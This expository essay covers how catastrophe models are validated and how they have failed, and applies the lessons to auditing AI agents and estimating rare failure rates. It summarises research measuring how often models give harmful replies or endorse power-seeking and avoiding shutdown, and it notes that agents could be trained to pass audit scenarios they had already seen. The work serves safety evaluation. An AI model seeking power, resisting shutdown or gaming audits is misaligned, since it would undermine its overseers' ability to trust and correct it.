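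The same review shows how much a model can depend on a few recent storms. Verisk had added the 2021 and 2022 seasons, which included Hurricanes Ian and Nicole, to its storm record and built a new event set from it. These changes raised the model's average annual loss for the state by 7.7%.

Much of the evidence is confidential. The Commission discusses trade secrets in closed meetings, and reviewers have to delete the company's confidential files. The company can remove trade secrets from the team's report and withhold the comparison with Citizens' claims, but it must publish comparisons with other insurers' claims. Outsiders can therefore read a good deal about why a model passed, but they can't repeat the audit.

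The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and explains that this does not necessarily mean that the model "conforms exactly to known facts". Acceptance is good evidence that the model has no obvious faults, but much weaker evidence that its 250-year loss is correct, because nobody has 250 years of suitable records to compare it with.

### The validation paradox

Only three hurricanes in Florida's 125-year record came ashore in the northeast of the state, all below Category 3. Suppose one model predicts a hurricane of Category 3 or above there once every 100 years, and another once every 500 years. The chance of seeing none in 125 years is 29% under the first model and 78% under the second. The record fits the 500-year model better but doesn't rule out the other.

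Modelers most need synthetic storms in places with few recorded ones, but they can't check the synthetic storms there. Romero and colleagues call this the validation paradox. A comparison across a whole ocean has more data but can hide local errors. Sample size also affects which model looks best. The models' rankings changed when Romero and colleagues cut every synthetic set to 942 storms, the number in the record.

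The arithmetic is similar for any rare event. If a model's 100-year wind speed for a site is correct, the chance of a stronger wind in 50 years is 1 − e^(−50/100), or 39%, so there is a 61% chance that a 50-year record contains no wind above that speed. The table shows what 50 years of records would contain if the true return period were different.

| True return period of the wind speed | No stronger wind in 50 years | One | Two or more |
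|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| 100 years | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 50 years | 37% | 37% | 26% |

If a model predicts that winds above a given speed will occur once every 100 years on average, 50 years without them is weak evidence that the model is right, because this would happen 37% of the time even if such winds were twice as frequent as predicted. Two such winds in 50 years would not prove the model wrong either, because there is a 9% chance of at least that many if it is correct.

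Checking a hazard map at many sites provides more data, but a single earthquake shakes many sites, so they are not independent tests. *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance* (Stein, Spencer and Brooks, 2015) compared an Italian hazard map with about 2,200 years of historical shaking at 800 sites. If the map was right, shaking should have exceeded the mapped level at about 471 sites, but it did so at only 2. The chance of so large a mismatch would be about 10^(−179) if the sites were independent. With an average correlation of 0.36 between sites, the chance rises to 4.7%, because the 800 sites then provide about as much information as three independent ones.

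Stein and colleagues chose that correlation only as an illustration. They think much of the mismatch probably comes from the historical catalog, which may be incomplete and understate past shaking. A failed comparison can mean the record is wrong, the map is wrong, or both.

### Testing maps against simple baselines

A model can also fit the record fairly well without being better than a much simpler one. Weather forecasters routinely check whether their forecasts are more accurate than using the average for that date, or assuming that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Stein, Geller and Liu (2011), in *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*, argue that earthquake hazard maps should have to pass similar tests. They also warn against giving a map credit for an earthquake that led its makers to redraw it, which they compare to shooting at a barn and then drawing circles around the bullet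 holes.

After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, Geller argued that a map showing equal hazard everywhere in Japan would be better than the official one. *Comparing the Performance of Japan’s Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps* (Brooks, Stein and Spencer, 2016) tested this idea with 510 years of shaking records. It compared official maps from 2008 for four return periods with two alternatives to each. The uniform map gave every site the official map's median value, and the randomized map shuffled the official values among the sites.

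They used two measures, and lower is better for both. The exceedance gap is the difference between the share of sites where shaking should have exceeded the mapped level and the share where it did. The squared misfit is the average squared difference between the mapped shaking and the strongest recorded shaking. Brooks (2019), in *Assessing the Performance of Earthquake Hazard Maps*, gives the scores:

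| Return period (years) | Gap: official | Gap: uniform | Gap: randomized | Misfit: official | Misfit: uniform | Misfit: randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 475 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 975 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 2,475 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The uniform map had a smaller exceedance gap than the official map at every return period, and the randomized map did at all but the shortest. The official map always had the smallest squared misfit. On the 475-year map, shaking should have exceeded the mapped level at 66% of sites but did so at only 27%, so the official values were generally too high. But they were higher in roughly the right places, and shuffling them destroyed that pattern. The official map would therefore be the best of the three for deciding which towns to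 strengthen first. Its exceedance gap matters more to an insurer, because insurance prices depend on the probabilities being right.

Brooks also found that smoothing the official maps over about 75 kilometers improved their score on one measure, so the maps may contain more local detail than the evidence supports.

The official mapmakers did not fit the maps to these shaking records, but they knew about many of the past earthquakes, so this was not a true back-test. Ishikawa, Okumura and colleagues (2011) reported a more favorable comparison in *Validation of the Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan*. They made maps for four 30-year periods, the earliest starting in 1890, and found them consistent with the shaking in those periods. The two studies covered different lengths of time, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

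A forecast for a short period is easier to test properly. The US Geological Survey made one-year maps for the central and eastern United States, where oil and gas companies cause earthquakes by injecting wastewater underground. Brooks and his co-authors compared the 2016 map with the shaking that people reported that year, and it did better than any map they had tested before. The 2017 map did worse, because there was much less shaking than it predicted. Brooks's simulations showed that the shortfall was very unlikely to be chance. The probable cause was that companies had injected less wastewater, partly because of new regulation. (Near-term hurricane models, which look a few years ahead, allow a slower test of the same kind.)

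### What an audit of agent scenarios would require

People also control much of the hazard from AI agents, and they can change it faster than oil companies change their injection rates. An audit of an agent's scenario set could use much of Florida's procedure, but it would need more frequent tests and stricter rules about what the developer can see beforehand.

The scenario writers would have to file their estimates with the auditor before the test period begins. Severe failures will probably not occur in the following month, so the estimates should also cover milder ones that will. The auditor could then compare the estimates with simple baselines, as in this invented example of one month's failures:

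| Failure | Scenario set's estimate | Actual count | Previous month's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the wrong file | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| Emails the wrong person | 20 | 24 | 22 |
| Makes a payment twice | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Deletes a file without permission | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The average squared error of the estimates is 38. A baseline of 20 for every failure has an error of 114. Stein and colleagues suggest a skill score, which is one minus the model's error divided by the baseline's error. Here it is 1 − 38/114 = 0.67, so the scenario set is much better than assuming that all four failures are equally common. But repeating the previous month's counts has an error of only 6, and against that baseline the scenario set scores −5.3. The previous month's counts can't predict a failure that has never happened, so the scenario set may still be useful. Its writers would need to explain why readers should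 trust its rates for rare failures when its rates for common ones are less accurate than the previous month's counts.

The auditor would also need to test the parts separately, by checking the simulated tasks against real use and comparing the estimated cost of a failure with what companies paid to repair similar damage. As in Florida, the developer should vary the uncertain inputs together, such as how often the agent meets a hidden instruction and how often it obeys.

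Repeated runs call for the same caution as the Italian sites. If an agent deletes files in 500 of 10,000 runs because it misreads the same error message, the auditor has found only one cause of failure. The audit should report the number of distinct causes as well as the overall failure rate.

Auditors should test the version of the agent that customers use, on scenarios that include some the developer has never seen. If the developer had seen every scenario, it could train the agent to pass those without making it safer in others, much as a modeling company could retune its model to match the claims on Florida's forms.

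Approval would also have to expire sooner. Florida revises its hurricane standards every two years, but a developer might replace an agent's underlying model several times in that period. A new model, tool or permission should trigger at least a partial retest, because results for the old agent may not apply to the new one.

Some scenarios would have to stay secret to remain useful as tests, but the auditor could still publish the estimates, the actual counts and any corrections it required. The developer should also disclose whether each rate in the scenario set comes from recorded failures, experiments or expert judgment. Readers could then see which rates the auditor had been able to test.

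## Case reports: how catastrophe models have failed

Auditors can check a catastrophe model's estimates for fairly common events, but for the rarest ones they must wait for a disaster. Several disasters since 2005 have exposed serious errors. Some models set the maximum size of an event too low or left out a whole type of damage. In other cases, modelers raised a yearly rate on little evidence, or a change to one model affected much of the insurance industry at once. These cases help explain how models fail but not how often, because people write more about errors than about good estimates, such as AIR's for Hurricane Andrew.

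### An earthquake too large for the map

Japan's government published its first national earthquake hazard maps in 2005. A committee of leading seismologists divided the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under northeastern Japan, into segments and gave each a maximum magnitude. The limits were 8 to 8.3 in the north and below 7.5 in the south, according to *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, an AIR article by Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar (2011). The committee expected a large earthquake off Miyagi, with a 98% chance of magnitude 7.4 or more within 30 years, but not one near magnitude 9.

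The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake began off Miyagi on March 11, 2011, and ruptured five fault segments. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) recounts that the earthquake released about 150 times as much energy as the one the mapmakers had expected, and that its tsunami overtopped 10-meter sea walls. More than 19,000 people died or went missing. The 2010 map had given the area less than a 0.1% chance of strong shaking in 30 years, or less than once in 30,000 years on average. However, Japan's official maps overestimated the hazard at most sites in Brooks's comparison.

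The low maximum followed from an assumption about how the fault breaks. An earthquake's magnitude depends on its seismic moment:

moment = stiffness of the rock × area that breaks × average slip

The committee assumed that fault segments would break separately, except for two off Miyagi that had broken together before. This assumption ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake. When the seismic moment is multiplied by some factor, the magnitude rises by two-thirds of the base-10 logarithm of that factor. Suppose five equal segments can each produce an earthquake of magnitude 8.2. If they break together with the same slip, the moment is five times as large and the magnitude is 8.2 + ⅔ × log₁₀ 5, or about 8.7. Larger breaks usually slip farther too. With three times the slip, the moment is 15 times as large and the magnitude is about 9.0.

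The assumption seemed reasonable at the time. Japan's record of large earthquakes, complete since 1600, contained only four of magnitude 8 or more on the Japan Trench, none close to 9. A 1980 theory also held that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur only where a young plate slides quickly under another, and the Pacific plate off Japan is among the oldest. But the theory was also based on a short record, because seismologists have been able to measure such earthquakes reliably only since about 1950, and fewer than one occurs per decade worldwide. The theory would have limited the 2004 Sumatra earthquake to about magnitude 8. By 2007 researchers had shown that the pattern disappeared with newer data, but the mapmakers had not yet revised their limits.

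Because the committee relied on the record since 1600, it also gave little weight to the tsunami of 869. Geologists had published evidence of its deposits in 2001, but Stein and colleagues write that seismologists tended to play down such evidence. Some villages had stone tablets that marked the height of past tsunamis and warned people not to build any lower.

The plates' movement was another warning sign. They converge by about 8 centimeters a year, or 32 meters in 400 years, but earthquakes in that time had released only a small fraction of the accumulated energy. Satellite measurements suggested that the fault was storing much of the movement, although some scientists thought the plates were slipping past each other without earthquakes. In 2011 the fault slipped 25 to 30 meters near the epicenter.

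Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar defend the modelers for leaving out a five-segment earthquake, explaining that the modelers considered it too uncertain to include. Nobody had a record of one, so a modeler would have had to guess both its return period and the time since the last one. But leaving an event out gives it a rate of zero, which is also a guess. With the weighting Woo recommends, a modeler who saw a 10% chance that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur there every 1,000 years could have used a yearly rate of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

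They also argue that the loss was not a surprise, even though the earthquake's size was, because insurers prepare for a level of loss rather than a particular event. AIR estimated insured property losses of $20 billion to $30 billion. This is a fair point for an insurer that covers buildings across Japan, since a smaller earthquake closer to Tokyo could cost as much. But it doesn't help the engineers who designed sea walls for the largest tsunami that the forecasts allowed. Testers of AI agents would repeat the engineers' mistake if they tested each safeguard separately and took the worst result as the limit, because several safeguards could fail together.

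### A rate that five years could not test

Hurricanes cost US insurers more than $80 billion in 2004 and 2005. In 2006 AIR, RMS and EQECAT, then the three main modeling firms, released "near-term" models that estimated the risk for 2006 to 2010 instead of the long-term average. Clark, who had left AIR and founded a consulting firm, reviewed the models in an article for the Society of Actuaries (2009). AIR based its rates on a forecast of sea temperatures, while RMS combined statistical methods with the opinions of hurricane experts. EQECAT used only the years when the Atlantic was warm, which were half of the historical record. All three firms put expected losses at least 35% above the long-term average.

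They had some evidence for an increase. Smith (2010), in *Challenges in Catastrophe Modeling*, a presentation for EQECAT, counted 49 hurricanes of Category 3 or above in 58 warm years (0.84 a year) and 28 in 51 cool years (0.55 a year). The difference is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance.

Losses then fell well short of the estimates. The table combines figures from Clark's article with figures PropertyCasualty360 reported from her firm's later update.

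| | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Long-term average | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured losses, 2006–2009 (billions of dollars) | 48.8 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 40 | 13.3 |
| Hurricanes reaching the US, 2006–2008 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4 |

Clark calculated these predictions by applying each firm's percentage increase to the long-term average loss, which she put at $10 billion a year. The firms did not publish the predictions themselves. Clark concluded that near-term projections were not credible enough for setting prices or deciding how much capital an insurer needs.

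RMS replied that she had misunderstood the models' purpose. It argued that they give an average over many five-year periods, and that the result of any one period is "just one sample from a broad distribution of possible outcomes."

A rough calculation supports RMS on this point. Smith gives the standard deviation of yearly hurricane losses as about $22 billion. If years are independent, the standard deviation of total losses over four years is $22 billion × √4 = $44 billion. Actual losses were $35.5 billion to $41.3 billion below the near-term estimates (0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations) and $26.7 billion below the long-term average (0.6 standard deviations). Four years of data were therefore too few to refute either kind of model.

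Standard deviations are only a rough guide here because annual losses include many cheap years and a few extremely expensive ones. In Smith's data, 12 seasons account for more than two-thirds of all losses since 1900, adjusted to present values. If the chance of such a season is 12 in 110 each year, the chance of four years without one is (1 − 12/110)⁴, or 63%. If these seasons were 40% more common, that chance would still be 52%. The other seasons average about $4 billion or less, so a four-year total near $13 billion is ordinary if it includes none of the 12 most expensive kind.

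Hurricane counts vary less than losses, but they don't settle the question either. They only weakly favor the long-term average. If the expected total for 2006 to 2008 was 7.2 landfalls, as RMS's model implied, the chance of four or fewer was 16%. If it was 5.1, the long-term average for a three-year period, the chance was 42%.

PropertyCasualty360 reported another defense from Smith in 2011. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, while the models estimated $12 billion to $13 billion. The starting year does matter, but the firms built these models in response to the 2004 and 2005 seasons, so those seasons can't fairly be used to test them.

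Annual losses vary so much that the models are very hard to confirm, as well as to refute. A 40% increase is worth $4 billion a year. Insurers would need (2 × 22 / 4)² = 121 years of losses for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors, but the models covered five. AIR cut its increase from 40% to 16% after one year, and RMS later lowered its increase from 40% to 25%. Clark reports that the higher estimates disrupted insurance markets near the coast. RMS submitted its near-term model to Florida's commission but withdrew it, and as of 2009 the commission had not accepted a near-term model from any company. An AI developer could repeat this episode by raising a scenario's rate after two bad months and then treating one quiet month as proof that the new rate was wrong.

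### Damage that nobody modeled

When Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, 2005, RMS estimated insured losses at $10 billion to $25 billion. It raised the range to $20 billion to $35 billion on September 2, after surveys of wind and storm surge damage (Insurance Journal, *RMS Revises Hurricane Katrina Loss Estimate to $20-$35 Billion*, 2005). That range still excluded the flood in New Orleans, where levees had failed. A week later RMS added $15 billion to $25 billion for the flood, for a total of $40 billion to $60 billion (Insurance Journal, *New Orleans Flood Adds $15-$25B in Hurricane Katrina Insured Losses*, 2005). Insurers eventually paid more than $41 billion, according to figures cited by the claims industry group CLM.

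RMS's first estimate may have been too low partly because it came before anyone knew the extent of the flooding. But the storm surge models had also not included levee breaches, as Clark wrote in Carrier Management (2015). An insurer that used them to prepare for a hurricane in New Orleans would not have found losses from breaches at any return period. Storm surge had flooded the city before, in 1915, 1947 and 1965, according to maps in Ellingson's presentation for RMS, *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats* (2007).

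Modelers also misjudged the surge itself. Their usual method calculated it from the storm's strength at landfall, but a surge builds up over the storm's whole life at sea. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by landfall and still brought a Category 5 surge (Kistler, *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*, 2011). Clark called Katrina "a very tricky storm" in Claims Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025), but she has also argued that the models could have anticipated a total loss that large, and that insurers relied too heavily on one figure, the probable maximum loss. A company might take that figure from a Florida hurricane and overlook a dangerous concentration of buildings elsewhere.

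Some of the error came from the insurers' own data. Clark says their records often gave the wrong location for commercial buildings and understated their value, and that this problem persists. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, RMS found that some clients had undervalued apartment buildings by 40% to 50%. Entering half of a building's true value halves the modeled damage, even if the storm simulation is perfect.

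After Katrina, RMS began to model how one kind of damage leads to another. Ellingson describes houses where a storm tore open air-conditioning ducts and let in rain. Because residents had evacuated, the water sat for two weeks in summer heat, which made repairs much more expensive. A shortage of builders and materials raises costs further, and political pressure can lead insurers to pay for damage that their policies exclude. These effects are small in ordinary storms, so a damage curve fitted to ordinary storms will miss them.

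When Thailand flooded in 2011, catastrophe models also did not calculate contingent business interruption, the insurers' term for income a company loses because its suppliers cannot deliver. The floods stopped work at the same time in many factories built on former rice fields. Thailand made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, so companies in other countries lost income, and insurers had no modeled figure to compare with their claims. Lloyd's estimated its total liability from the floods at £1.4 billion, according to the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by insurers, modelers and Oxford researchers.

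Seven years later, *Managing Physical Climate Risk* (Golnaraghi, Nunn and colleagues, 2018) still listed this kind of loss among the gaps in existing models. It explains that modeling firms have mostly expanded where insurers wanted to buy models. That is a reasonable business decision, but it leaves risks without a model until a large loss creates demand.

In 2024, Hurricane Helene caused severe flooding and landslides far inland, including around Asheville, North Carolina. Claims Journal reported that the insurance broker Jencap concluded that traditional models had focused on the coast and underestimated inland flooding. This criticism is less precise than the evidence from Katrina, because the article gives no modeled loss to compare with the actual one. Many of the flooded homeowners had no flood insurance, so the models may have missed much more of the total damage than of the insurers'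 losses. Clark describes a circular problem in which insurers won't offer flood coverage without a good model, while people in vulnerable areas can't afford the coverage.

A scenario set for AI agents would have a similar gap if it included the cost of restoring deleted files but not the income the company's customers lost while waiting.

### When many insurers use the same model

In February 2011 RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model, which assumed stronger inland winds and more vulnerable buildings and used a new storm surge model. Insurers' modeled losses generally rose by 20% to 100%, and some estimates for Texas doubled, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). RMS's *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) reported that the 100-year loss for the industry as a whole rose by about 50%.

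The effect depended heavily on location. In Louisiana, average annual losses from wind rose by 50%, according to minutes from the state's insurance commission, LPCIC (2011). Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) reported that they rose by only 6.5% in Florida, and that the risk fell in some coastal areas, including Miami-Dade.

Michael Kerner of the insurer Zurich objected that his company's portfolio was essentially the same as the day before. "Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed," he said. RMS defended the revision by citing better evidence, including ten times as many wind measurements and more than $2 billion of claims from Hurricane Ike. RMS also checked the model against losses from more than 20 hurricanes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Releases Latest U.S. Hurricane Models* (2011).

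Kerner was right that the buildings had not changed, but the old and new estimates could not both be right. If the new one was correct, an insurer that held just enough capital for the old 100-year loss had only two-thirds of what it needed. Many companies would have had this shortfall at the same time. In a 2011 survey of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda, 94% of respondents used RMS's model, alone or with others. By 2017 that share had fallen to 81%, but the share using only one firm's model had risen from 39% to 59%. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) gives the survey results and suggests that European regulation contributed to this dependence by requiring insurers to use certified models.

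The 2011 revision also affected investors in catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but can lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. RMS's estimates of expected losses on these bonds doubled on average. The rating agency Standard & Poor's put 17 bonds on watch for a possible downgrade, and agencies eventually downgraded 12.

Prices moved much less. Before the revision, investors typically wanted extra interest of twice the expected loss plus 5 percentage points, so a bond with an expected loss of 1% paid 7% in extra interest. When RMS raised that expected loss to 2%, the same rule gave 9%, but bonds kept trading at about their old prices. Nakada thinks investors had already allowed for errors in the model. They may also have doubted the new version, since other firms' models gave lower losses.

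Reinsurance prices for large US property insurers rose by more than 10% that summer. An executive at the reinsurer Munich Re attributed much of the increase to the new model, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011), but large disaster losses and lower investment income also contributed. The insurer XL compared the new version with its internal models and found no effect on its business. The revision therefore affected many companies at once, but those with a second source of estimates had less reason to react.

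Heinrich and colleagues used a simulated insurance market to study what happens when insurers share a model. The market had four regions and up to four risk models. The models were equally accurate overall, but each underestimated the risk in a different region. They ran the market 400 times for each number of models, with the same sequence of disasters, and counted the occasions when more than 10% of firms failed. They repeated the simulations with a smaller safety margin for insurers.

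| Number of models in use | Large waves of failures, standard safety margin | Large waves of failures, half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 10,323 |

With the standard safety margin, using four models instead of one reduced these waves by about 63%. The total number of bankruptcy events changed little, so the main benefit was that fewer firms failed together. But the safety margin mattered more, since one shared model with the standard margin led to far fewer large waves than four models with half the margin.

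Using four models helped partly because Heinrich and colleagues gave each one a different blind spot. Real models are less independent because modelers fit them to much of the same history. AIR had also revised its hurricane model in 2010, which changed its estimates of average annual losses for Guy Carpenter's clients by anywhere from −21% to +62%. Jensen's *Understanding the Patterns & Complexity of U.S. Hurricane Model Changes* shows that both modeling firms had drawn on new data from recent hurricanes. If those storms were unrepresentative, comparing the two firms' models would not reveal it.

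Software engineers have encountered the same problem when using a method in which separate teams write the same program, and the answer given by most of the versions is accepted. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party cites an experiment in which independent programmers made similar errors in the same places, which made the majority's answer less reliable than expected. Likewise, companies that test their agents with scenarios from different suppliers could all miss the same failure if every supplier used the same language model to write the scenarios.

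## Controlled experiments: measuring failures too rare to see in ordinary tests

Even thousands of runs of the same scenario give testers little information about an AI agent's rare failures. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. An agent that completes 1,000 runs without failing could therefore still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. At a dollar per run, that would cost $3 million for one scenario.

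Developers still report such zeros. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model had no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs. That result rules out only failure rates above about 0.11%. In their own example, they trained a model to write more secure code and tested it before and after. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failures, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to find out.

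Measuring a rate is harder than setting an upper limit on it. Testers need about 100 failures to get the standard error down to 10% of the rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calculates that this takes about 100 billion runs for an event with a probability of one in a billion. Researchers have tried to avoid needing so many runs by extrapolating from near misses, or by making failures more common in the test and correcting the estimate afterward.

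### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a 1,000-year flood from 50 years of river levels.

Suppose testers score the severity of each run and record the highest score in every batch of 100 runs. The highest score in 10,000 runs is the highest of 100 such batch maxima. If the distribution of maxima settles into a fixed shape as the batches grow, taking the maximum of many maxima must give the same shape again, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only three families of curves have this property. One is the Gumbel family, whose simplest curve gives a probability of e^(−e^(−x)) that the maximum is at most x. The probability that the largest of n such maxima is at most x is that expression raised to the power n, which equals e^(−e^(−(x − log n))), the same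 curve shifted right by log n.

A single formula covers all three families:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the curve's location, σ sets its scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail falls. As ξ approaches 0, the formula approaches the Gumbel curve. The table applies the formula to the strongest wind of each year at an invented site, with μ = 40 and σ = 5 meters per second.

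| ξ | Family | Tail | 10-year wind | 100-year wind | 10,000-year wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Weibull | Ends at a fixed limit, here 90 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| 0 | Gumbel | Has no limit but falls exponentially | 51 | 63 | 86 |
| 0.1 | Fréchet | Has no limit and falls slowly | 53 | 69 | 116 |

The three curves nearly agree on the 10-year wind, but their 10,000-year winds range from 70 to 116. Fifty years of records typically leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.1 in ξ, which is too large to reliably tell the curves apart. The theory also assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and it doesn't provide a way to calculate how large a sample must be before the distribution of its maxima is close to its final shape.

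The cyclone model STORM simulates 10,000 years of storms, enough to count many rare winds directly and check fitted distributions against those counts. For return periods above 100 years, distributions fitted to STORM's storms usually gave higher wind speeds than direct counting did, possibly because STORM limits how strong a storm can become, while many fitted curves have no such limit. Direct counting is safer when there are enough events to count, but there are usually too few rare agent failures to do this.

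### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, applied this theory to language models. They wanted to use a test of 1,000 or fewer queries to forecast the worst result among tens of thousands.

An ordinary test records only whether each reply is harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior in question. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A test with no failures can therefore still show how close each query came to causing one, just as river levels are informative even in years without a flood.

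They converted each probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Probabilities can't exceed 1, but the scores have no upper limit. Jones and colleagues assumed that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which fixes the shape parameter at 0 instead of estimating it. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score, S, then falls in an approximately straight line:

log S = a × score + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they extended the line to the point where S is 1/n and converted that score back to a probability.

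In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 0.00001 (10⁻⁵), and the riskiest in 1,000 about 0.001 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk from −5 to −3, or to 60% of its former size. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks to 60% again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
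|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.00001 | 10^(−5) |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.001 | 10^(−3) |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.016 | 10^(−1.8) |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.083 | 10^(−1.08) |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and the base models behind them on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

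The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, so ordinary queries largely determined its tail. Those forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, and by larger amounts.

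The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Small probabilities can add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.00001 probability of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

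In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 complete replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions instead of one fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The experiment most relevant to agents used 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), each giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a different job or personality. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers may differ from what it would do with real tools.

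All these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest matching the two by using past queries or a small trial release, but attackers adapt to a model's defenses, and users find new tasks for a more capable model. The experiments also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion real ones would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

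### When the line bends

The ten highest scores can follow a straight line even if higher scores would depart from it. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled "toxic". They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it extrapolated only about eightfold.

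They trace such errors to three causes. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can push it either way, depending on whether the true tail is heavier or lighter than the fitted line implies. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one, but 100,000 real prompts would include about ten. Neither a line nor a better curve fitted to the other prompts could account for the trick.

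Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for real use. They made a forecast from the small set, compared it with the worst scores in the larger one, and adjusted the model to reduce the difference. They used only adjustments that lowered a task's risk score, to keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

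The experiments used language models that had to keep a password secret and a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into rare traps. On new tasks, the method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 for the password and 14 for the grid, making typical errors about 8 and 4 times smaller. Ordinary safety training cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6 in the password task. In the grid, however, training the agent to perform better improved the forecast about as much as the method did.

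The approach is promising for dangers that developers can already include in training. A trick that attackers invent after release would be missing from both training sets, so training could not have made the model's response to it predictable.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing rare cases more often than they occur, then reweighting them to recover the true probability. For a language model, testers can make an altered version that fails more often and run that instead. They then multiply each failure by a weight:

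weight = probability of this run in the real model / probability of this run in the altered model

A language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so testers with full access to both versions can calculate the weight exactly. In the invented example below, an agent can fail in two ways, and the testers run the altered version 1,000 times.

| Failure | Probability, real agent | Probability, altered agent | Weight | Count in 1,000 altered runs |
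|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 200 |
| Overwrites files | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 100 |

The estimated failure rate is (200 × 0.004 + 100 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 5% of the rate. Plain testing of the real agent would need about 380,000 runs to be as precise.

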